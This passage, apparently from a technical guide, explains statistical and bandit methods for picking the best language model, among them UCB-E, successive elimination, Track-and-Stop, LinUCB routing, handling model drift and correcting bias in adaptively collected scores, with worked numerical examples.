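where n is the number of times the model has been used. When the budget runs out, it picks the model with the best average. UCB1 has the same form with 2 ln t in place of a, which is why it tests weaker models too rarely for a reliable final pick in long runs. UCB-E makes a proportional to the budget. With H for the difficulty sum, Audibert and colleagues' analysis covers values up to

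a = (25/36) · (T − K) / H,

and at that value the chance of a wrong pick is at most 2TK · exp(−(T − K)/(18H)).

The chooser doesn't know H and has to guess it. If the guess is too high, a is too small, and a good model with unusually bad results may never get the evaluations that would correct its average. If the guess is too low, the rule gives weak models too many evaluations. Audibert and colleagues considered estimating H during the run, but they could not prove that this works in general and doubted that it does.

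The formula is also a poor guide for short runs. With 2,000 evaluations in the running example, it sets a to about 1, while UCB1's 2 ln t reaches about 15. UCB-E at this setting explores more than UCB1 only with budgets above about 41,000 evaluations. The upper bound on the probability of a wrong pick stays above 5% until about 436,000 evaluations. For a choice among a few models, successive halving or Successive Rejects is easier to run and doesn't require guessing the gaps.

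### Why stopping at the first significant difference fails

Someone choosing between two models without a fixed budget may test for a significant difference at intervals and stop when one appears. If the models are equally good, each test adds another chance of a false alarm. The table gives the probability of at least one false alarm when the tests are evenly spaced and each is run at the 5% level.

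| Number of checks | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Someone who checks after every 100 evaluations, up to 2,000 per model, makes 20 checks and has a 25% chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist. The error rate rises because they stop when the results happen to be misleading, before collecting the later results that would have corrected the error.

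With no limit on the number of checks, a false alarm is certain eventually. According to the *law of the iterated logarithm*, the average after n evaluations keeps returning to about √(2 ln ln n) standard errors from its true value. That distance grows extremely slowly but without limit, and it passes 1.96 at about 900 evaluations. Jamieson and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Johari, Pekelis and Walsh that demonstrated the problem for companies that monitor online experiments as results come in.

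For a few planned checks, a stricter threshold is enough. With five, requiring a difference of 2.41 standard errors each time keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. For checks after every evaluation, the chooser needs an *always-valid* confidence bound, which holds at all sample sizes at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Jamieson and colleagues prove that this one does, for scores between 0 and 1:

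U(n) = √(ln(4n²/δ) / (2n)).

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality. At any one sample size n, the average is further than U(n) from the true mean with probability at most δ/(2n²). Summing this over every n gives about 0.82δ, because the sum of 1/n² is about 1.64. The probability that the average is ever further than U(n) from the true mean therefore stays below δ, however many checks are made.

The protection makes the bounds wider. After 500 evaluations of A, with δ = 5%, the always-valid bounds are 0.13 on either side of the average, compared with 0.034 for an ordinary 95% interval. Part of the difference comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which would give 0.061 even for a single check.

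### An elimination run with models A to D

*Successive elimination*, which Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour proposed in 2006, uses these bounds to drop models and to decide when to stop:

1. Start with all K models active, and replace δ by δ/K in the formula for U.
2. Evaluate every active model once.
3. Drop each model whose average plus U is no higher than the leader's average minus U.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one model is left, and pick it.

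If every average stays within its bound, the rule drops a model only when another one is truly at least as good, so the best model survives. All the bounds hold at the same time with probability at least 1 − δ, however often the rule checks them.

In the running example with δ = 5%, U(n) is √(ln(320n²)/(2n)). The table shows when the rule drops each model if each model's average equals its true value.

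| Model dropped | Evaluations of each active model | U | A's lower limit | Dropped model's upper limit | Total evaluations so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 790 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 3,160 |
| C | 3,030 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 9,880 |
| B | 33,240 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 70,300 |

Without elimination, the test would take about 133,000 evaluations with the same bounds, so dropping C and D early saves 47% of them. But the remaining 70,300 evaluations are still about seven times the 10,000 requests in the example, and nearly all of them go to separating A from B.

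Allowing a tolerance shortens the run. If a loss of 0.04 per request doesn't matter, the chooser can stop once the bounds rule out any remaining rival being more than 0.04 better than the leader. For A and B, this happens at about 7,400 evaluations each. The total falls to about 18,600, and the guarantee becomes a 95% chance that the pick is within 0.04 of the best.

### Track-and-Stop and a sharper test

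Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, replaced the separate bounds with a direct comparison of two models. For A and B, it is

Z = n_A · kl(average_A, m) + n_B · kl(average_B, m),

where m is the average of all their scores pooled together and kl is the divergence from the Lai–Robbins bound. Z measures how much better two separate success rates explain the results than a single shared one. For success-or-failure scores, Garivier and Kaufmann proved that a chooser may check after every evaluation and stop when Z exceeds

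ln(2t(K − 1)/δ)

for the leader against every rival, where t is the total number of evaluations. The chance of a wrong pick is then at most δ, however the chooser divided the evaluations among the models. The proof limits the chance that a weaker model ever passes this threshold against the best one, so the same test can also drop models one at a time.

With it, the elimination rule in the running example drops D after about 190 evaluations of each remaining model, C after about 625 and B after about 5,670. The total is about 12,200 evaluations, less than a fifth of what the simpler bounds require.

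Garivier and Kaufmann also worked out how best to divide the evaluations. The ideal shares make every possible wrong conclusion equally hard to reach. For the four models, they are about 49% for A, 47% for B, 3% for C and 1% for D. These shares depend on the unknown success rates, so the *Track-and-Stop* method estimates them as it goes:

1. Evaluate every model once.
2. Calculate the ideal shares as if the current averages were the true success rates.
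3. If any model has fewer than √t − K/2 evaluations, use the one with the fewest. Otherwise use the model that is furthest below its ideal share.
4. Stop if the leader passes the test against every rival. Otherwise return to step 2.

The forced evaluations in step 3 serve the same purpose as random picks in epsilon-greedy.

Track-and-Stop would take about 11,800 evaluations in the running example, only 3% fewer than elimination with the same test. Elimination with the new test also came close to Track-and-Stop in Garivier and Kaufmann's simulations, which used four and five options with success rates between 0.18 and 0.5. Elimination is therefore good enough for choosing among a few models, and it doesn't require calculating ideal shares.

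As δ shrinks toward zero, no method with the same guarantee can need appreciably fewer evaluations than Track-and-Stop, but at ordinary error rates there is room for improvement. For δ = 5%, Garivier and Kaufmann's lower limit in the running example is about 2,200 evaluations on average, less than a fifth of what Track-and-Stop takes. Much of the excess comes from its cautious threshold. In their simulations, Garivier and Kaufmann tried a lower one, ln((ln t + 1)/δ), which had no proof behind it at the time and was still more cautious than necessary. In the running example, it would reduce the average to about 4,400.

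The 2,160 evaluations of an equal, fixed-size test are enough only because the chooser planned the test around a gap of 0.04. The lower limit means that a method that has to work for any gap needs at least about 2,200 on average, even though it can give C and D fewer evaluations.

### Predicting the scores of unanswered questions

Language models tend to fail the same questions, so a program can predict many of a model's scores without running it on those questions. *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (2025), by Jin Peng Zhou and colleagues, showed that such predictions can speed up the search for the best model.

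The predictions may be wrong in one model's favor. Suppose a model has answered 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions, 160 of them correctly. The program predicts 720 correct answers on the other 800, but the true number is 640. Treating the predictions as real scores gives an estimated accuracy of 0.88 instead of 0.80.

PULSE, a method from Tolochinsky and colleagues (May 2026), corrects this error by comparing predictions with real scores on randomly chosen questions, much as human checks are used to correct a judge. In the example, the real scores are on average 0.10 lower than the predicted ones. The predictions for 800 questions therefore include 80 correct answers too many, and subtracting these lowers the estimate to 0.80. PULSE also gives the predictions less weight when they prove uninformative, and it uses UCB-E to decide which model to run next.

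Tolochinsky and colleagues tested PULSE on stored right-or-wrong scores. They learned the characteristics of the questions from older models, then searched for the best of 1,000 newer ones. The best model led the second best by about 1, 2 or 3 percentage points. Running all 1,000 models on the larger of the two benchmarks would take 12 million calls, but the searches used at most 540,800. PULSE needed up to 46% fewer calls than plain UCB-E to find the best model in 95% of 500 repetitions.

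A version that treated predicted scores as real, without correcting them, did worst on both benchmarks at every gap and budget. It did worse even than using no predictions.

This evidence is purely experimental. Tolochinsky and colleagues prove a lower limit on PULSE's chance of success, but that limit is below zero at the setting they used, a = 1, so it guarantees nothing. The savings depend on having past scores for many models on the same questions, which a company testing four models on its own requests won't have.

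### Choosing which questions to label

When running the models is cheap but experts have to supply the correct answers, the chooser should limit labels rather than model calls. If A and B give the same answer to a question, they get the same score, so labeling the question doesn't help determine which is better. In the earlier paired example, A and B are both right on 74% of the questions, so they give the same answer to at least that many. Of 200 shared questions, the chooser therefore has to label at most 52 to compare them, with no loss of precision.

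Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, extend this idea to many models and to answers that differ by degrees. Their method, Select-LLM, first has every model answer every question. Then it works as follows:

1. Give each model the same probability of being the best.
2. Find the question on which the likely best models disagree most, and have an expert answer it.
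3. Raise the probability of each model according to how closely its answer matches the expert's.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels run out, and pick the most probable model.

To measure disagreement, the method takes every pair of models, multiplies the similarity of their answers by both models' probabilities, and adds up the results. A low total means that the most probable models disagree. Pairs that include an unlikely model add little to the total, so the later labels go to questions that separate the most probable models.

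Durmazkeser and colleagues tested Select-LLM on stored answers from 156 models on 23 datasets for tasks including mathematics, translation and summarization. For each dataset, they drew 1,000 random sets of 200 to 1,000 questions. Select-LLM found the best model with fewer labels than the strongest of five other methods on every dataset. The reduction ranged from 14.9% on Russian–English translation to 81.8% on one version of a summarization test. When they accepted any model within 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of the best score, Select-LLM needed fewer labels in 68 of 69 comparisons.

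Stopping early can be risky, however. Durmazkeser and colleagues tested Select-LLM on the mathematics test GSM8K with just enough labels for it to find the best model in 70% of the sets. In the worst 5% of sets, its pick scored at least 14.4% below the best model. With the same number of labels, that figure was at most 2.6% for every other method, including random selection.

Select-LLM has no rule for when to stop collecting labels, and no proven error rate. The chooser has to set the number of labels beforehand, so it is a fixed-budget method. It selects questions on which the models disagree more than usual, so a model's average on them does not estimate its success rate on ordinary requests.

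### Finding the best model from pairwise preferences

Preferences between two answers, unlike scores, may not produce a ranking of the models. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, found a cycle in votes on visual tasks from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro more often than not, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Gemini 2.0 Flash.

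Their method, published in September 2026, assumes only that one model, the *Condorcet winner*, beats each of the others more than half the time, so it doesn't need a ranking. Gharat and colleagues found such a model in all seven sets of preferences they examined, although they had to leave out models with missing prices or comparisons. If no such model exists, there is no correct answer for the method to find.

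A model can be ruled out as the winner once one opponent is shown to beat it more than half the time. That opponent doesn't have to be the best model, so the method can save money by using a cheaper one. Suppose model 1 costs $4 per answer and models 2 and 3 cost $1 each. Model 1 beats model 3 in 65% of comparisons, and model 2 beats model 3 in 60%. The result against model 1 is more decisive, but each comparison costs $5 instead of $2. Ruling out model 3 is therefore cheaper with model 2 as the opponent, and model 1 then needs to be compared only with model 2.

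Gharat and colleagues built this into a version of Track-and-Stop and proved that its cost is the lowest possible as δ shrinks to zero. In the example, their formula gives a saving of only about 4% over a version that ignores prices. If model 1 cost $19, the saving would be about a third.

On four sets of Chatbot Arena preferences, the method cost between 2.4% and 5.9% less than the version that ignored prices. The two larger savings, on text and search tasks, clearly exceed the random variation across the 100 trials. The savings on image generation and visual tasks are within that variation.

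Changing the stopping rule made a bigger difference than taking prices into account. When Gharat and colleagues kept the cost-aware choice of comparisons but used always-valid confidence intervals to decide when to stop, the average cost fell by a further 40% to 48% on three of the four sets and by 4% on the fourth. All these tests used a permitted error of one in ten billion, far stricter than choosing a model requires, so the savings at an ordinary 5% may differ.

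## When the best model depends on the request or changes over time

To search for the best model is to assume that one model is best for every request and will stay best. If different models are better for different requests, using the overall best model for everything gives some users worse answers than necessary. If models, prices or requests change, another model can become the better choice without anyone noticing.

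### Two kinds of request

Suppose that half of the requests in the running example ask for writing and half for code, and that A and B have different strengths.

| | Success rate on writing | Success rate on code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| A for writing, B for code | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Always using A gives 8,200 successes in 10,000 requests. Sending the code requests to B gives 8,800, although B is the worse model on average. A larger test of the overall success rates would only confirm A's lead.

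When requests fall into two known types, the chooser can run a separate copy of epsilon-greedy or Thompson sampling for each. This becomes impractical when requests differ in topic, length and language, because most combinations are rare. A contextual rule instead describes each request by a list of numbers, its *features*, and learns to predict each model's reward from them.

### LinUCB step by step

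Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, introduced LinUCB to pick news stories for visitors to Yahoo's front page. Applied to AI models, the rule predicts each model's reward as a weighted sum of the request's features, then adds a bonus for uncertainty. For each model, it stores a matrix M and a vector v. With d features, the steps are:

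1. For every model, start with M as the d × d identity matrix and v as a list of d zeros.
2. Write the next request's features as a vector x.
3. For each model, estimate the weights as θ = M⁻¹v and calculate index = xᵀθ + α√(xᵀM⁻¹x).
4. Use the model with the highest index and record its reward r.
5. For that model only, add xxᵀ to M and r · x to v. Then return to step 2.

The first part of the index is the predicted reward. The second is large when the model has answered few requests like x, even if it has answered many of other kinds.

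x can be (1, 0) for writing requests and (0, 1) for code requests. A model with S successes in n requests of one type then has a predicted reward of S/(n + 1) for that type and a bonus of α/√(n + 1). The next table uses invented records and α = 1.

| Request | Model | Uses | Successes | Predicted reward | Bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | A | 99 | 89 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
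| Writing | B | 24 | 17 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| Code | A | 49 | 36 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Code | B | 15 | 13 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 1.06 |

LinUCB sends writing requests to A and code requests to B. A greedy rule that ignored the request type would use A for both, because A has succeeded on 84% of its requests and B on 77%.

LinUCB has only one setting, α. The proven confidence bound uses α = 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2), or about 2.4 for δ = 5%, but Li and colleagues note that this value may be larger than necessary. On more than 33 million recorded events, LinUCB earned 12.5% more clicks than a standard rule without features, and its advantage grew when data were scarcer.

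### What the extra learning costs

LinUCB estimates one weight per feature for each model, while a rule without features estimates only one average per model. With 26 features and three models, LinUCB estimates 78 weights instead of three averages.

How many more evaluations this takes depends on the gap between the models within each type, which in the example is 0.20 for writing and 0.12 for code. About 20 writing requests and 60 code requests per model give a 95% chance of ranking A and B correctly on each type, by the formula used for the overall comparison. This is far fewer than the 540 needed to rank their averages, because the gaps within each type are much larger.

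Small differences take many evaluations to detect. If there were five request types and the success rates of A and B differed by 0.04 in each, each model would need about 540 evaluations per type, or 2,700 in total. For a type that makes up 2% of traffic, the chooser would need about 54,000 requests to collect 540 evaluations of each model. Choosing the better model for that type would add at most 8 successes per 10,000 total requests, so it is better to pool the type with a similar one.

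### BARP and feedback from the chosen model only

*Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, by Wei and colleagues, presents BARP, a router that learns only from the score and cost of the model it picks, whereas many routers learn from data in which every model has answered every question. A neural network takes the request and the user's weights for quality and cost, and gives each model a probability. During training, BARP picks a model at random according to these probabilities. If the reward is above the current batch's average, BARP raises that model's probability for similar requests. After training, it always uses the most probable model, so it no longer explores.

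BARP averaged 73.6% on five kinds of task used in training, compared with 70.9% for always using the largest model and 65.4% for GraphRouter, a router trained on all models' scores. On three new kinds of task, BARP averaged 66.1%, the largest model 64.5% and GraphRouter 52.5%. Averaged over both groups, BARP cost half as much as GraphRouter and a seventh as much as the largest model.

The gain in quality over the largest model comes entirely from two question-answering datasets, one in each group. On the other four familiar tasks, BARP averaged 81.2% and the largest model 81.3%, so BARP's main benefit on those tasks is its lower cost.

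Wei and colleagues also trained epsilon-greedy, LinUCB and linear Thompson sampling on the same features. Epsilon-greedy scored 65.6%, linear Thompson sampling 64.3% and LinUCB 61.7%, the reverse of the order that Sridhar and colleagues found. But epsilon-greedy also spent more, so its reward may not have been higher. BARP scored 74.3% in this test, and still scored 74.0% when its final network was replaced with a linear layer. That small drop casts doubt on Wei and colleagues' conclusion that choosing well requires a nonlinear policy.

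The training was also easier than learning from live traffic, where a request normally comes once and one model answers it. BARP went through stored benchmark data 100 times and drew a model again each time, so it could learn several models' scores for the same question.

BARP treats each request as a separate decision, but in a conversation, one answer changes what the user asks next. *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits Under Unstructured Context Evolution* (Poon, Dai and colleagues, 2026) adapts LinUCB to users who refine a request over several steps, without trying to predict how the request will change.

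### Forgetting old scores

A plain average gives a score from last year the same weight as one from today. There are three common ways to favor recent scores:

- A *constant step size* s replaces the 1/n in epsilon-greedy's running-average update, so each new evaluation of a model reduces the weight of its earlier ones by the fraction s.
- A *sliding window* uses only scores from the last W requests.
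- *Discounting* multiplies the weight of every score by a number γ slightly below 1 at each request.

With a constant step size, the record of an unused model stays as it is. With a window or discounting, it fades, and a rule with an uncertainty bonus will eventually try the model again. *Ballad* (2026), a study of choosing language models to search for new algorithms, describes a sliding-window version of UCB with

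index = average over the window + β√(ln(min(t, W)) / n_W),

where n_W is the number of times the rule has used the model within the window and β controls the amount of exploration. A model with no uses in the window has an infinite index, so the rule must try it again.

Lee and Wong (2026), in *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets*, show that short windows follow changes quickly but need more scored answers, while long ones keep obsolete data. To address this, they score a random share of requests on every model. In a synthetic simulation with 4,800 requests and two sudden changes, a rule with a 700-request window achieved about 97% to 98% of the value of one that knew the true averages. But it scored 28% of requests on all four models, which in a real service would add about 0.84 calls per request, nearly doubling the total.

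Forgetting also discards data that are still correct. If B improves at code but not at writing, a window drops its old writing scores too. *PEARL* (2026) describes a method that forgets selectively, based on where its predictions start to fail. On data from 1,500 users and 21 language models, with simulated changes in the users' preferences, the method beat a greedy rule by 4.0 points and NeuralUCB by 2.5.

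### How long a change goes unnoticed

Suppose epsilon-greedy has run for 10,000 requests with a 10% exploration rate and plain averages, and A has led throughout. B has been tried at random about 250 times, with an average of 0.78. The provider then improves B, raising its success rate to 0.90.

To reach A's average of 0.82, B has to make up 250 × 0.04 = 10 successes. Each new try makes up 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08 of a success on average, so B needs 125 more tries. At one try per 40 requests, this takes 5,000 requests and loses about 400 successes.

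A different exploration rate would not shorten this wait. At 1%, B would have had only 25 tries and would need only 12.5 more, but these would come once in 400 requests, which is again 5,000. On average, the wait is

requests so far × old gap / new gap.

After 100,000 requests, the wait would be 50,000. The same formula applies when the leader gets worse. If A fell from 0.82 to 0.70 after 10,000 requests, its average would also take about 5,000 more requests to drop below B's.

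With a constant step size, the wait no longer grows with the length of the run, but it depends on the exploration rate. The table gives the average wait after B's improvement, ignoring random variation in the scores. The second column shows how often A's average would be above B's before the change if both models had many evaluations.

| Step size | Chance that A is ahead before the change | Requests until B leads, ε = 10% | Requests until B leads, ε = 1% |
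|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 67% | 320 | 3,200 |
| 0.02 | 76% | 800 | 8,000 |
| 0.01 | 84% | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| 0.005 | 92% | 3,200 | 32,000 |

A larger step size shortens the wait but makes the averages noisier. With a step size of 0.02, each one is never more precise than a simple average of about 100 evaluations, however long the rule runs.

Exploration must also continue. At an exploration rate of zero, B would get no requests, so its improvement would go undetected. A rate that falls over time has nearly the same effect in a long run. With a rate of 1/√n, each model gets only about 2.5 random tries in the 10,000 requests after the first million.

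These waits are long compared with the pace of releases. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Neon, released on November 18, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, or about one every 12 days. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported a slower pace in September. A service with 1,000 requests a day takes under two days to handle 1,600 requests, but one with 100 a day takes 16 days. With plain averages, the smaller service would need 50 days to handle the required 5,000 requests, long enough for four more releases at Google's November pace.

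Prices also change, but the chooser can see the new prices without evaluating anything. When Neon came out, its tokens cost 50% more than those of its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon, which was on discount until November 30. Neon's tokens were 25% cheaper than Carbon's at Carbon's standard price. A chooser who has stored the number of tokens in each answer can recalculate average costs on the day a price changes.

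### Adding and retiring models

Most new releases have new names, so they become new arms. If epsilon-greedy explores on 10% of requests and a fifth model is added, random picks give the new model one request in 50. Suppose its success rate is 0.88, while model A's is 0.82 and well established. The new model needs about 80 evaluations for a 95% chance that its average is above A's. Getting them through random picks alone takes about 4,000 requests.

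Sending a new model a block of requests on arrival is faster. Trying a model as weak as D 20 times loses only about 4 successes compared with using A. However, a new model with a success rate of 0.88 has an average below A's after 20 tries about one time in five, so it needs further exploration.

A small improvement in quality is hardly worth testing for on its own. Neon scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' general index, one point above Carbon. Reliably detecting a gap of 0.01 in success rates takes about 8,600 separate evaluations of each model, and another model may be out by then. Neon also cost 17% less per task than Carbon at standard prices, which was a clearer reason to switch.

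The chooser retires a model by deleting its record. If that model had the highest average, the next choice depends on the other models' averages, which is another reason to keep them up to date.

Some services can run only a few models at once and change them only at set times. Li and Li (2025), in *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs*, divide the run into stages. At the start of each stage, their method, StageRoute, chooses which models to deploy, using optimistic estimates of quality and cost so that newcomers get a chance. Within the stage, it divides the requests among these models while staying within a cost budget and each model's capacity. With T requests, S stages, N models in total and at most M deployed at once, the regret is at most of order

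√(M · S · T) + N · T / (M · S),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of learning about the deployed models, and the second comes from good newcomers that are waiting for a place. Li and Li recommend about T^(1/3) stages.

They also proved that when the best model keeps changing, no rule can guarantee regret below order T^(2/3), even if it can run every model and switch at any time. In their proof, a different model is slightly better in each period, and the period ends before any rule can reliably identify that model. With fixed models, the best guarantee is of order √T. Multiplying the number of requests by 100 therefore multiplies the regret by 10 with fixed models and by about 22 when the best model keeps changing.

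Li and Li simulated 36,497 requests using stored scores from RouterBench. Five models were available at first, a new one became available every 5,000 requests, and at most five could run at once. StageRoute soon settled on nearly the same models as a rule that was given all the averages. It did best when it could change models every 1,000 requests, close to the 1,100 that the T^(1/3) formula gives. The requests were drawn at random from a fixed set, so the simulation tested the arrival of new models but not changes in the traffic or in existing models.

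### ParetoBandit

*ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) tested a router on price changes, a silent decline in quality and a new model. The router uses LinUCB with a discount factor of γ = 0.997, so a score's weight falls to about 37% after 333 requests. Its exploration bonus also grows for models that have been idle. The router sends each new model 20 forced requests because the bonus, scaled by α = 0.01, may be too small to ever make it try a new model.

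The chooser sets a limit on the average cost per request. When recent spending is above the limit, ParetoBandit raises a penalty on expensive models and temporarily excludes the most expensive ones. When spending is below the limit, it lowers the penalty. The router needs this control because forgetting makes its estimates for expensive models it has not used lately less certain, which leads it to try them again. In the price test, a version with forgetting but no budget control spent up to 5.5 times the limit, while ParetoBandit exceeded it by at most 4%.

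The tests used 1,824 benchmark questions and three models costing from $0.00003 to $0.015 per request. Each test of a change had three phases of 608 requests: normal conditions, the change and a return to normal.

- When the most expensive model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, became almost free, the router used it more, and average quality rose by 0.071 under the tightest budget and 0.018 under the loosest.
- When Mistral Large's score dropped by 18% to 0.75, its share of requests under the middle budget fell from 71% to 50%. After it recovered, average quality returned to 97.5% of its original level.
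- When a good, cheap newcomer arrived, the router adopted it within about 142 requests in all 80 trials. In another test, it rejected a poor newcomer every time.

Half of the requests still went to Mistral during its decline, but the budget left few alternatives. Gemini cost more than 20 times the limit, and the cheapest model's normal average was only 0.04 above Mistral's reduced score.

Live traffic would be harder than these tests. ParetoBandit started with knowledge from 8,374 other questions that all three models had answered. It then received a stored judge score for every answer, with no delays or missing ratings. The changes it faced were sudden and artificial. Taberner-Miller names live deployment as the next step.

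A memory of 333 requests may also be too short for right-or-wrong scores. If epsilon-greedy explores at a 10% rate and a rival gets 2.5% of requests, the rival would have the equivalent of only about 17 evaluations at any time. Its average score would have a standard error of about 0.1, more than twice the gap between A and B.

### When few answers get a score

The waits calculated above assume that the chooser scores every answer. If it scores only a random tenth of them, the waits with a constant step size are ten times as long.

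Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, studied which answers to score when the budget covers only some of them. At regular intervals, their method scores the past request that adds the most information, usually one unlike those already scored. Using stored scores for six models over 60,000 rounds, they compared this method with scoring the latest request. The table gives the total regret.

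| Requests scored | All six models scored, informative request | All six models scored, latest request | Only the model used, informative request | Only the model used, latest request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 673 | 632 | 3,583 | 3,790 |
| 5,000 | 214 | 219 | 2,296 | 3,021 |
| 10,000 | 128 | 129 | 1,839 | 2,538 |
| 20,000 | 74 | 76 | 1,568 | 2,091 |

Choosing informative requests reduced regret by 5% to 28% when only the used model's answer could get a score, but made no clear difference when all six models got a score.

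Scoring all six models on the same requests helped much more. With 1,000 requests, this took 6,000 scores and gave a regret of 673, while scoring only the model used gave a regret of 1,839 even with 10,000 scores. The 5,000 extra model calls would add about 8% to the 60,000 the service makes anyway, so they are worthwhile if scoring an answer costs more than producing one.

If extra calls are not possible, the chooser can first score the answers from randomly picked models. With four models and a 10% exploration rate, epsilon-greedy sends 7.5% of requests to the three models other than the current leader. A budget for scoring 10% of answers covers all of theirs and a random sample of the leader's, so those three models get as many evaluations as they would if every answer were scored.

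## Reading results from data the selection rule collected

Each model's average score in the selection log is not an ordinary estimate of its success rate, because the scores partly determined how many evaluations each model got and which model won.

### Two biases in opposite directions

Suppose two models both succeed 80% of the time. After 20 evaluations each, one has an average of 0.90 and the other 0.70, by luck. The rule gives the next 180 evaluations to the leader, which succeeds on about 144 of them. Its total is then about 162 successes in 200, or 0.81. The other model gets no more evaluations and stays at 0.70.

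The winner's average of 0.81 is slightly above its true rate of 0.80. But the two models are equally likely to win, so over many runs the average for a model named in advance is halfway between 0.81 and the loser's 0.70. That is 0.755, well below the model's true rate of 0.80.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that greedy, epsilon-greedy and several other rules produce the downward bias whenever the number of rounds is fixed beforehand. The bias arises because, as already seen with epsilon-greedy, these rules correct an overestimate much faster than an underestimate.

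Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give the size of the bias for a model named in advance:

bias = −Cov(average, number of evaluations) / E[number of evaluations].

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when high averages tend to go with many evaluations. In the example, the covariance is 4.95 and the expected number of evaluations is 110, so the bias is −0.045.

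Plain greedy has a much larger bias in the running example. In about 17.5% of runs, A's first answer fails and greedy never tries A again, so A's average stays at zero. This alone lowers A's expected average in a long run from 0.82 to at most 0.68.

Random picks reduce the bias slowly. Nie and colleagues simulated epsilon-greedy with 10% random picks and two options, whose mean rewards were 1.0 and 0.75 and whose noise had a standard deviation of 1. After 16 rounds, the plain averages were about 0.25 too low, as much as the gap between the options. In long runs the bias practically disappeared, whereas under the greedy rule it was still 0.2 after 1,000 rounds.

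A rejected model's low average may therefore be too low. *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas, 2020) describes a company that tests prototypes and approves each one whose average crosses an upper limit during the test. The averages are too high over all outcomes, but too low among the prototypes the company discards. Someone who knows only about the overall bias would conclude that the discarded prototypes are even worse than they look, when they are probably better.

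### How much the winner's score is inflated

Suppose four models each have a success rate of 0.80 and get 100 evaluations. The standard error of each average is 0.04. The highest of four independent normal variables is expected to lie about 1.03 standard errors above their common mean, so the expected top average would be about 0.84. With 20 such models, it would be about 0.87.

Real differences between the models reduce the inflation, because luck then has less influence on which model wins. If A and B get 100 separate evaluations each, the winner's average is about 0.018 too high, compared with 0.0025 if they get 540 each. The average is most misleading when the worse model wins. With 100 evaluations each, B wins about 24% of the tests, and its expected average in those tests is 0.82, which is A's true rate.

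Public leaderboards have the same problem. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 benchmarks and estimated that the top score on each was too high by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 entries and 500 tasks, two entries tied for first at 79.2%, and the estimated excess was 0.9 points. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

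Their correction needs no new evaluations if every model has answered the same questions:

1. Draw a random sample of the questions, with replacement. For SWE-bench Verified, they drew 268 of the 500.
2. Rank the models on this sample, and note how far the winner's score exceeds its own score on the full set.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and average the excess.
4. Multiply by the square root of the sampled share, since the full set is less noisy than the sample, and subtract the result from the reported top score.

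To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark and rescored them on the other half. The correction removed much of the inflation in the winner's score, reducing the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73.

The way a test ends can also inflate a score. If a chooser evaluates A only until its first success, A's expected average is about 0.90 instead of 0.82. Shin and colleagues proved that when lil'UCB, a method for finding the best arm, uses the data to decide when to stop, its estimate for the arm it reports is always biased upward. The upward bias from stopping and choosing outweighs the downward bias from uneven sampling there.

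### Fresh evaluations of the winner

The simplest fix is to evaluate the winner again on new questions after the choice is final, and report only the new score. About 350 new evaluations are enough to estimate A's success rate to within 0.04 at 95% confidence. Reporting how much better A is than B requires new scores for both models, because B's old average is still biased.

The questions must be new to the whole process, including any work on prompts. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied what happens when developers tune a model's instructions and report the result on the same benchmark questions. In their experiments with eleven open-weight models, the best tuned version's score could overstate its performance, and reporting that score could change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped. They propose fixing the shortlist of versions first,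 then using separate questions. They repeatedly split these questions in two, use one part to weight the versions and the other to score them, and average the results.

Nie and colleagues tested a variant that collects the fresh scores during the run. Each time the rule picks an option, it takes two scores, one to guide later choices and one only for the final estimate. This removes the bias but leaves half the scores out of the estimate. For epsilon-greedy, the mean squared error was 23% to 35% higher than with plain averages. A retest at the end takes fewer evaluations, since it covers only the one or two models that matter.

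### Random rounds and inverse-probability weights

When a retest is not possible, the random rounds in an epsilon-greedy log can serve as a small randomized experiment. At a 10% rate, each of the four models gets about 250 random picks in 10,000 requests. Earlier scores don't influence these picks, so an average over the random rounds alone has no sampling bias. The log has to mark every random round, including those that happened to pick the leader. The average is less precise than one over all the data because it uses fewer evaluations. If A led throughout, it has about 9,250 evaluations, and this method uses about 250 of them.

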